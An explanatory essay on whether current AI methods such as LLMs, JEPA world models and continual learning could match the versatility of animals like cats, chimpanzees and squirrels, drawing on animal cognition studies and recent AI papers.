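# Whether current AI methods could reach animal-level general versatility

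## What animal versatility is, and what counts as a current method

Versatility is the ability to reach goals in many kinds of situations, including ones neither trained for nor foreseen. For example, a cat that moves to a new house finds the food, the warm places and a way onto the shelves within a day or so. Researchers disagree about whether today's machine learning can produce as much versatility as a cat, a mouse or a chimpanzee has. The answer bears on whether AI could ever escape human control.

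Two events in 2026 show why the question is hard to settle with individual results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four and a half months before the proof's release, Yann LeCun (2026) wrote on X that there are still no robots "nearly as smart as a house cat". LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and ran AI research at Meta for 12 years.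 He also has a stake in the matter, since he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion to build an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the networks behind today's chatbots, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). The proof doesn't refute his post, because a system could prove any number of theorems and still be unable to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

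### Skill, breadth and adaptation

LeCun's post combines several complaints. He says we still lack cars that can drive themselves anywhere ("level 5" in the industry's terms), cars that learn to drive in a few hours of practice as a teenager does, and household robots that can do what a ten-year-old can do the first time someone asks. A level-5 car could in principle come from training on enormous amounts of driving data. Learning to drive in a few hours requires sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. The household robot would have to do a task without any practice at it.

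Skill is how well a system does one task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, had a great deal of it. But it learned by playing millions of games against itself and could apply none of what it learned to other tasks, as *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) points out. Breadth is the number of different tasks one system can do tolerably well, and a modern LLM has more of it than any animal and probably any person. Adaptation is how quickly a system goes from failing to succeeding at something nobody prepared it for.

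Versatility requires both breadth and adaptation, but only enough skill to reach the goal. Breadth and adaptation are easy to confuse because they can look identical from outside. A model trained on ten thousand kinds of task has breadth, but it may still be helpless at a new kind.

The best-known formal definition leaves this distinction out. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Shevlin and colleagues cite, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the sentence into a formula:

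Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and V is the agent's expected reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The score doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its abilities, so an agent that had practised in every environment beforehand would score the same as one that worked out each environment when it first encountered it. This is a serious gap when comparing animals with machines, because machines have often practised beforehand and their makers can't always say how much.

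### What a chimpanzee does with a clue

One close study of adaptation in an animal is *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), which tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. The animals were orphans living at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and they took part only if they wanted to (Flam, 2025, *Chimps can do something that AI can't*).

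In the first experiment, 15 chimpanzees chose between two closed boxes. In one condition, the weak clue came first. The experimenter shook a box so that a piece of wood rattled inside, and the chimpanzee chose a box. The experimenter then turned the other box around to show food behind a glass pane, and the chimpanzee chose again. In the other condition, the same clues came in the opposite order. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025), which reproduces the procedure, also describes filler trials that ended after one clue and one choice, with the chimpanzee receiving whatever its box held. Because of these trials, the chimpanzees could not tell in advance whether their first choice would be final.

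An animal that always trusts the latest clue would switch boxes in both conditions, and one that never changes its mind would switch in neither. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the weak clue, a rattle, came before the strong one, the sight of food (χ² = 14.03, p < .001). The pattern held in a second experiment, where the rattle was the strong clue and the weak clue was a trail of food leading to a box (χ² = 20.52, p < .001). Both test statistics come from *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract.

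In both experiments, the animals may simply have chosen whichever clue was most striking. The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* include this explanation among the rival models that the researchers fitted. In their rational model, belief at the second choice depends on the sum of the first and second clues, while in the "cue saliency" model it depends only on the stronger clue. Both models predict the same switching for these boxes. Jan Engelmann, who co-wrote the study, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass the tests up to this point.

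The later experiments distinguish between the explanations. The team added a third box with no clue and then took away the box with the strong clue. An animal that had registered only the most striking clue would now have to guess, but the chimpanzees mostly went to the box with the weak clue. The team also tested the effect of repetition. After a chimpanzee had chosen, the experimenter either shook the other box again, which added no information, or let the animal hear another piece of food drop into it. The chimpanzees changed their minds significantly more often after the new drop, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* (2025).

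The last experiment tested whether 22 chimpanzees would change their choice after learning that a clue had misled them. An animal that had picked a box because it rattled saw the experimenter take out either a stone, which explained the noise, or a leaf, which didn't. An animal that had seen an apple through blurry glass then saw either that the apple was a picture stuck to a screen or that the screen was clear. Neither the stone nor the picture was itself evidence for the other box, but the chimpanzees switched to it more often than they did after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and about equally for sights and sounds. Engelmann told Krywko that, across the whole study, the animals followed the evidence in about 80 percent of cases and about 18 in 20 individuals fitted the pattern.

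Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent their evidence explicitly and reflect on it. The chimpanzees' choices are well established, and the reflection is inferred from them, which outside specialists find reasonable. Christopher Krupenye of Johns Hopkins University accepted the inference in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, but stayed agnostic about what the thoughts could consist of in an animal without language. The small number of trials matters more for versatility. In the first experiment, no chimpanzee had more than four test trials with each order of clues, which leaves little room for learning the right pattern by slow trial and error. But looking for hidden food is about as natural a problem as a chimpanzee could face, and an experiment with boxes provides almost no evidence about the breadth of its abilities.

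Researchers in comparative cognition, which uses behavioral tests to study mental abilities across species, measure breadth with batteries of tasks. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* describes a battery of 16. Some test object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. In these, the ape has to find a reward after the experimenter has moved it under cover, or has rotated or swapped the containers. Others test tool use, requiring the ape to rake in food with a stick or distinguish a tool that works from one that can't. Object permanence is common among animals, and *Evidence of object permanence, short-term spatial memory, causality, understanding of object properties* lists cats, dogs, goats and several birds that have it. Skill with tools is more uneven. Wild chimpanzees choose efficient stones and leaves for a job but have trouble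 understanding the properties of unfamiliar tools, according to *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*. Because animal versatility also has limits, a fair test of machines shouldn't require more than animals can do.

### How a current system is made

"Current methods" here means deep neural networks that learn by prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning, as in the leading systems of 2026. A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they store what the network has learned. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights.

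Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the process for an LLM. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the true word more probable. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the true word. The error is about 0.7 when that probability is 50 percent and about 4.6 when it is 1 percent, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over trillions of words, this training forces the network to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people and things behave, because all of these help it predict the missing word.

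A pretrained network continues text. To make it answer questions or carry out tasks, developers train it further, partly by having it imitate good examples (for robots, usually recordings of people performing the task) and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from a program that checks a proof or runs some code. With a program, developers can repeat the process millions of times at little cost.

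After that, the developer usually freezes the weights, so conversations with the model don't change them, whereas an animal's brain keeps changing all day. The model can still adapt to information in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Given three examples of a made-up code, for instance, it can often continue with a fourth. This adaptation is lost when the input is removed, unless another program saves notes and feeds them back in.

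Flam presented the chimpanzees' achievement as something AI cannot do, but the study tested no AI. The nearest evidence comes from *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which tested nine open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models were led to the same prediction in different ways, for instance by seeing a record of outcomes or just being told a rate, and were then given new evidence. An ideal reasoner would hold on to the prediction in proportion to the amount of evidence behind it. The form of the evidence affected these models more than the amount, and the largest did no better than the smallest. They seem weak at what the chimpanzees did well, but the test was different, and the largest models had about 32 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

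### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that what is easy for animals is often hard for machines, and vice versa. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could play checkers or do well on intelligence tests long before they could match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing, walking and grasping feel effortless because they rest on hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so we don't notice how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard because we are bad at it, but it may need much less computation than we imagine.

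A more mundane explanation, which fits current methods at least as well, is that data and feedback are easier to get for mathematics than for physical skills. Mathematics is already written down, and a computer can check an answer at once. Nobody has written down what a cat's paws feel on a loose shelf, and if a robot falls off one, someone has to pick it up before it can try again.

Moravec's paradox describes where progress has been slow, but it doesn't imply that progress must stop there. Recognizing objects in pictures was one of the tasks it classed as hard for computers, and neural networks now do it routinely. Many of them use the convolutional design that LeCun built in the late 1980s.

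### Three claims about what is missing

People who argue over whether "current AI" can get to animal-level versatility are usually defending one of these claims:

- Scaling is enough. More data, larger networks and more training of the present kind will produce the missing versatility.
- Additions are enough. The present kind of network is a sound core, but it needs extra parts, such as a lasting memory or continual learning (learning that goes on changing the system during use without erasing what it knew).
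- A different approach is needed. Neither scale nor extra parts will do, because the way these systems learn is wrong for the job.

Before large language models made scaling popular, Shevlin and colleagues gave a reason to take it seriously. The psychologist Edward Thorndike held that learning by association underlies all animal behavior. If something like that is right, then reinforcement learning, which they call AI's version of associative learning, might achieve most of animals' versatility with bigger networks and more computation. They left the question open because nobody knew how animals achieve that versatility. Yann LeCun favors a different approach, in which machines learn a model of the physical world, largely from video. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses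 a new approach to AI* (2026).

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing these claims. "LLMs will never be as versatile as a cat" and "AI will be as versatile as a cat within ten years" sound like opposites, but someone who believes in additions to current methods can accept both. LeCun's position is hard to classify. The systems he proposes are still neural networks that learn by prediction, though they predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of the next word. He is a radical if that counts as a new approach, but much closer to the people he criticizes if it counts as a new training target for an old method. Mitchell reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued both that predicting text well requires a model of the world and that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Both can be true, because a model of the world can be real and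 still transfer badly.

The claims also differ in what evidence would count for or against them. If a robot fails in an unfamiliar kitchen in 2026, all sides can agree that present systems lack something. If such failures persist as models grow, that counts against the scaling claim, but not against the claim that current methods would work with additions. The case for a different approach requires failures that persist even after the obvious additions, and preferably another method that succeeds where those systems fail.

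### Can anyone rank a cat against a computer?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, thinks the dispute starts from a mistake. She told Flam that the notion of intelligence as a substance that comes in larger and smaller amounts is a "folk idea", common among AI researchers, that makes no sense in cognitive science. She thinks there are several kinds of intelligence, which trade off against each other. In an interview for Preposterous Universe's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, she borrowed a distinction from computer science between exploring, or trying things to find out how the world works, and exploiting, or using what one knows to get results. Children are built for exploring and adults for exploiting, so there is no good answer to which is more intelligent overall, and she holds that the same goes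 for machines.

A single scale of versatility would be a harmless shorthand if every ability rose and fell together. But when one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, their ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose, with invented scores, that a cat gets 9 for finding hidden food and 0 for proofs, and an AI model gets 2 and 10. The cat ranks higher only if finding food carries more than about 59 percent of the weight. Legg and Hutter's formula yields one number because it fixes the weights in advance, giving simpler environments more weight. Someone who cares about performance in a kitchen has no particular reason to accept those weights.

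Some evidence points the other way. Researchers have looked in many species for a general cognitive ability, meaning that individuals who do well on one task tend to do well on others, and have found consistent differences between individuals in insects, rodents and birds. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* cautions that nobody knows how reliable most of these tests are, so a low correlation might only reflect poor measurement. And a correlation among mice wouldn't let us rank mice and cats on one scale, let alone mice and software. Gopnik seems to be right about ranking. LeCun partly agrees, since he calls the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence) "nonsense" in the same post where he uses a cat as a yardstick.

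"Animal-level" can still be a meaningful term if it doesn't refer to a position on a single scale of intelligence. Shevlin and colleagues suggested "intelligence profiles", which record separately what kinds of learning and reasoning a creature or machine is capable of. On that approach, a machine reaches the level of a cat when it does at least as well as cats on each of a stated list of abilities, such as keeping track of hidden things, getting around obstacles and recovering from its own mistakes. It has to do this in places it has never been, with limits on how much it may have practiced. The abilities don't need to be weighted, because the machine has to match the cat on every one. The result applies only to that list and that species. A machine could reach the level of a mouse but not a cat, or fall short of both even if it could do things no animal can, such as proving theorems.

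## The argument that AI must learn how the physical world works

Yann LeCun thinks a cat copes with an unfamiliar room because it can predict the results of its own actions. Before it jumps, it has some idea of where it will land. In an April lecture reported by Brown University, LeCun defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. He also complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of what they do. The idea of a world model is older than AI research. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of reality and uses it to try out alternatives in advance, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026).

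LeCun's argument against relying on LLMs runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals choose what to do by predicting the results of their actions.
2. These predictions concern input that is continuous, noisy and high-dimensional, meaning that each moment of sight or touch consists of a great many numbers, most of which nobody could predict exactly.
3. Training a network to predict the next token of text (a word or part of a word) doesn't teach it to make such predictions.
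4. So larger LLMs with more text won't reach even a cat's understanding of the physical world, however good they get at mathematics.

Animals also act from habit, without predicting anything, so the first step of the argument applies to new situations, where no habit fits. In a September 2026 keynote, LeCun described a house cat that gets onto a tall cabinet by bouncing off a wall and the furniture. He said engineers can now build a robot physically capable of this, but not one smart enough to do it on its own. The keynote appears in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

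The keynote also explains why LeCun's July 2026 post dismissed the "G" in AGI. People can solve only a tiny fraction of the problems that mathematics could define, so in his view human intelligence is specialized and no intelligence is general. He would measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task and how many kinds of task it can learn quickly. That measure is close to versatility, so he objects more to the word "general" than to the goal.

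### Whether text can teach physics

Most of the dispute is about the third step. One of LeCun's reasons for it is that text contains too little information, which he supports by comparing an LLM's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. His other reason is that an LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token, because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in, which the current frame doesn't show. LeCun called the possible futures "basically an infinite list" in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder.

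The objection that a model cannot list infinitely many possible futures is weaker than it sounds. A model can be useful if it produces one plausible future at a time, as video generators such as Sora and Genie do. But a network that has to draw every leaf on a tree still wastes much of its capacity on details that don't affect what anyone should do.

Brown defended scaling. He compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, in which a simple rule applied on an enormous scale produced great complexity. He said that LLMs had solved Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found pathways for mathematics inside them that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was leveling off.

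Developments in mathematics have favored Brown's position. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) also reports LeCun's broader claim that LLMs cannot truly reason or plan, which is hard to maintain after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brown's reply therefore successfully defends the view that scaling can produce increasingly capable systems. It doesn't refute the third step, because mathematics, unlike a falling glass, is already written in symbols. A model can also predict text about the world well without learning a usable map of it. In a 2024 study that 蒋 describes, a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour.

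Another reply is that the leading models also train on images and video. This reply works against LeCun's claim as he still words it. In an interview reported on November 30, 2026, he again said that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence (新浪网, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). Companies no longer train their leading models that way, so he could be right about text-only training and still be wrong about those models.

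Adding pictures has not removed the weakness. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) found significant gaps between people and models that take in both images and text. *PhysCount* (2026) tests whether such models count physical things or mere appearances. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, miscounted by an average of 1.4 to 2.7, depending on the part of the test. These results show that the models tested lack something, but not whether more scale would supply it.

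### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. An embedding, also called a representation, is a list of numbers that summarizes an input. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains the version for still images, and the video version works in much the same way:

1. **Encode.** A neural network called the encoder turns the visible part of an image or video into a representation.
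2. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor, uses this to guess the representation of a part it can't see, such as a covered patch or the next second of video. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the representation that the encoder gives when it does see that part. Unpredictable details only add to the error, so the encoder learns to leave them out.
3. **Prevent collapse.** An encoder that gave the same output for every input would make the predictor's job trivial, and the error would be zero. This failure is called collapse. One recent version, LeJEPA, prevents it by requiring the representations of many different inputs to spread out in a bell curve, equally wide in every direction.
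4. **Plan.** For a system that acts, the predictor also receives a possible action. A search program tries many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the goal.

Suppose a cat's brain works this way and the cat wants to jump onto a shelf 1.2 meters up. (The numbers are invented.) Its encoder reduces the scene to a few quantities, such as the cat's height above the floor, the shelf's height and whether there is room to land. It leaves out the wallpaper pattern and the curtain's movement. From earlier jumps, the predictor has learned that a soft push lifts the cat 0.8 meters, a medium push 1.3 and a hard push 1.8. These heights differ from the shelf's by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 meters, so the cat chooses the medium push.

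If the shelf is 2.2 meters high, the cat cannot reach it in a single jump, but the search can chain predictions. A medium push takes the cat onto a chair 1 meter high, and a second medium push from there reaches 2.3 meters. The search can find this route even if the cat has never used that chair to reach that shelf, which is why LeCun expects world models to produce versatility. A real encoder would not label its numbers "height" or "room to land", and the predictor would have to learn the effects of a push from experience. But the encoder could still leave out details such as the folds of the curtain, which a system that predicted pixels would have to predict.

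### What video-trained models can plan

The best-known system of this type is V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of its training data, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. This shows that a system can learn such tasks mostly from video, but it doesn't show that predicting representations was better than predicting pixels.

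*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) made that comparison. The researchers froze several video encoders to prevent further learning. They attached the same kind of small predictor to each encoder, trained it on a simulated robot arm opening a drawer and closing a door, and used it to plan. The planner succeeded nearly every time with the two V-JEPA encoders, but failed in most attempts with encoders that had learned by reconstructing pixels or by matching related inputs and separating unrelated ones.

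The team then tried a task that the predictors had not trained on. The V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their earlier success rate. VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing pixels, never succeeded, and VideoPrism, another rival, succeeded in 5 of 40 attempts. This is good evidence for the second step of LeCun's recipe. But the encoders had also learned from different video collections, so the method of prediction may not explain the whole gap. The test also covered only one new task with the same simulated arm, a much smaller change than moving to an unfamiliar house.

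The predictions are also useful only over a limited range. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared plans based on V-JEPA 2.1, a later model, with plans based on a perfect simulator across 16 simulated tasks. The learned model could guide the search for a plan only when the goal lay close to the end of the sequence it had predicted. Extending the predictions all the way to the goal increased the useful range to at least 20 steps. The cat would likewise need to predict more than its jump onto the chair, because getting nearer the shelf isn't always progress.

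*stable-worldmodel* (2026), one of two preprints from LeCun's circle that appeared in late May, found that the models it tested were fragile. In one test, Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into position. Planning success fell sharply for most models after even mild changes to how the scene looked, whereas a cat can still jump onto a shelf after someone repaints it.

That seems to conflict with the robustness of the V-JEPA encoders. One plausible reason is that those encoders were trained on an enormous variety of video, whereas a small model built for one task is trained on very little. If so, LeCun's approach needs scale too. The same tests also showed that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. Training reduces prediction error, so a model could keep improving by that measure without becoming much better at choosing actions.

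### A proof about simple worlds

The other May preprint is theoretical. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when a JEPA is certain to recover the real quantities behind what it sees. Let z be those hidden quantities, such as an object's position and speed. The system never sees z, only an observation that depends on z in some complicated way, as an image depends on the objects in a room. In the world they consider, every hidden quantity follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and from one observation to the next it changes like this:

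z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

Here η is fresh random noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value persists. LeJEPA trains a model to make the representations of the two observations as similar as possible while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian.

The proof depends on how strongly different functions of z stay correlated between the two moments despite the noise. If the representation is proportional to a hidden quantity, the correlation is ρ. For a quadratic part it is ρ², for a cubic part ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any distortion therefore makes the two representations less alike, so the best possible encoder recovers the hidden quantities exactly, up to a rotation or reflection of the axes. Planning with the representation then gives the same plan as planning with the real quantities, provided that plans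 are scored by a measure that doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, such as distance from a goal.

The guarantee covers few real situations. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds where the hidden quantities are independent, keep the same overall distribution and change by added noise, it holds only for the Gaussian one. Whether a door is open or shut doesn't follow a bell curve, and a glass that has fallen off a table doesn't drift back up. Recovery gets worse gradually when training falls somewhat short of the optimum. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) has since extended the theory to systems that learn from actions, under its own assumptions. The main limit for LeCun's argument is that these theorems are about what a JEPA can learn, and don't prove the third step, that next-token prediction cannot learn the same thing.

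### A small model against much larger ones

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) compares the two kinds of training directly. The platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. The researchers tested this on 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten captions that a text model places nearest to that caption and the ten images that a vision model places nearest to that image, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and chance gives about 0.01.

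The text JEPA has 109 million weights and was trained without images. It was trained on the texts attached to 940 million web images to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. It scored 0.184 for agreement with the vision model DINOv2, which means the two models agreed on about 1.8 neighbors in ten. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 0.154, and Llama-3-70B scored 0.151.

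The fairer comparison used the same network design and source of text for both methods. Next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million training samples, and the JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million, about 42 times fewer. However, the JEPA's training also used information about which texts belonged to the same image. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave next-token prediction pairs of captions for the same image, and its score rose only from 0.042 to 0.043.

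Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an AI influencer as saying that LeCun "was right". At least on this measure, he was right that what a model is trained to predict can matter more than its size. But an image-captioning program had written two of the three texts for each image, so the "text-only" model indirectly received knowledge gained from pictures. When the researchers replaced the program's captions with paraphrases made from text alone, the score in a smaller run fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This weakens the comparison with the large LLMs, which also date from 2024, but not the comparison on identical texts.

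The result is also a problem for the third step of LeCun's argument. A model trained only on text formed a representation of the world that agreed better with vision. If a model can learn that much from captions, the trouble with LLMs may lie more in how they learn from text than in text itself. But agreement about which scenes resemble each other doesn't show that a model can act. Balestriero and LeCun say their analysis doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind a cat would need.

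Their paper includes a theorem that separately trained JEPAs will learn the same representation, up to a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments. It assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the world, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. It also assumes only one best solution, apart from rotations. Li points out that if every training pair shows exactly the same state twice, a huge variety of encoders do equally well, and two of them can have nothing in common. Balestriero and LeCun had conceded that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Li accepts the experiments as evidence for the point relevant here, that better training pairs give better agreement.

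### How different JEPA really is

LeCun ended his September keynote by telling researchers to stop working on LLMs and on generative models in general. His own method, JEPA, is closer to these models than his advice suggests, because it also trains neural networks by prediction. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA that pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation.

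So if JEPA produced a system as versatile as a cat, that would be a success for current methods. Even if all four steps of LeCun's argument are correct, they show only that scaling is not enough. A world model could be one of the additions that today's networks need.

Some results already suggest this. V-JEPA 2's developers connected it to an LLM, and the combination set records on several tests that ask questions about videos. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports that a world model can improve a vision-language-action policy, a program that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

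Melanie Mitchell says the term "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model has to include or whether having one would produce flexible intelligence. Her doubt applies whether a world model is added to current methods or replaces them. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is a large bet that world models would produce flexible intelligence. Its March 2026 funding round valued it at $3.5 billion before the new investment, but in early June it had about a dozen people and no product, according to Tech Times.

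## The argument that AI must keep learning and lacks what evolution built in

Even a good world model needs correcting when an animal or machine enters a new environment. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks animals make such corrections all their lives and LLMs never do. If he is right, machines learn too little during their lifetimes. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Other researchers think evolution gives animals an earlier advantage by equipping them before birth, so they can do well partly because they have less to learn.

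### Sutton's squirrel

Squirrels set a high standard for AI. According to *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), fox squirrels choose where to leap from by weighing the width of the gap against how much the branch bends, and they improve over repeated leaps from unfamiliar branches. Gray squirrels find nuts they buried days or weeks earlier, and they find their own more accurately than nuts other squirrels buried nearby, so they can't be relying on smell alone.

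Sutton argues that an animal acts, sees what happens and changes accordingly, while an LLM learns from what people wrote. He says this teaches it to predict what a person would say next, but not what would happen next. Patel objected that anyone can ask an LLM to predict how a user will respond. Sutton answered that the network doesn't change when such a prediction turns out wrong, so it isn't a prediction in any meaningful sense. He also said that nobody shows a squirrel which muscles to tense. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he argued that even a child who hears the word "Paris" has to discover how to make the sound with its own mouth.

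Sutton's main proposal for how experience teaches is temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward it can expect from its situation s. After each action it calculates how far the result differed from that estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the learner raises its estimate for the old situation and becomes more likely to repeat the action. In an invented example, a squirrel on a fence expects 2 nuts from a bird feeder. It jumps to a washing line, from which it expects 5. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the squirrel learns that the jump was a good idea before it has eaten anything. Sutton adds that an animal also learns a model of what its actions do, using everything it senses and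 not just rewards.

He thinks a system must never stop learning because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other minds and is vastly more complex than any one of them, so no amount of training can prepare a system for the particular house, client or branch it will encounter.

The complaint about imitation applies more to the LLMs of 2022 than to those of 2026. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, and a model that is rewarded for a correct proof has a goal in Sutton's sense. Sutton's reply to Patel on this point is plausible. He said mathematics is a special case because a mathematician starts from known rules, whereas anyone acting in the physical world has to find out the consequences of their actions.

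His complaint that models stop learning is true of most products, which use frozen weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that if the weights weren't frozen, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist.

### Why new learning overwrites old

A developer could leave the training switched on, but this causes trouble because a network uses the same weights for many different things. For example, a toy network with three weights, a, b and c, answers one question with a + b and another with b + c. It has learned the right answer to the first question, 1, with a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0. These weights give 0.5 for the second question, and the network now has to learn that the right answer is −0.5.

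Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers b and c by 0.5 each, because they contribute equally to the second answer. This corrects the second answer but reduces the first from 1 to 0.5. Lowering c alone by 1 would have corrected the second answer without changing the first, but nothing in the current error favored that solution.

Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Making models larger doesn't seem to fix it. *CLaaS* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones.

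In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the forgetting by teaching small Qwen3 models 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Many of the test questions required using a fact, for instance to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. When the training just repeated each fact, the final model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts. It answered 46 percent correctly when the training included 24 varied examples of each fact, such as paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences.

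A follow-up experiment traced the forgetting to how the later facts were taught. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied how they taught each. The model answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about the first fact if the later facts came with varied examples, but only 8 to 9 percent if they came as repeated statements. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The forgotten facts also left traces. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69 percent of the increase in log-probability that training had given to the statement of that fact.

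Twenty facts are far fewer than a squirrel learns in a season, and 46 percent is a poor score. But the improvement from 1 percent came entirely from better training examples, so at least some forgetting comes from how people train networks, not from the networks themselves. A more technical remedy, which pushed successive updates to affect the network in unrelated ways, made little difference.

### Why networks stop learning

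In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn. This makes forgetting a more serious problem, because a network may not be able to relearn what it forgot. The researchers took ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and paired up its 1,000 categories to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks got up to 88 percent right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did no better than a linear network, which can't learn intermediate features.

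The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that developers have also used on language models. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. PPO failed even when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. Most of the units in its network had become dormant.

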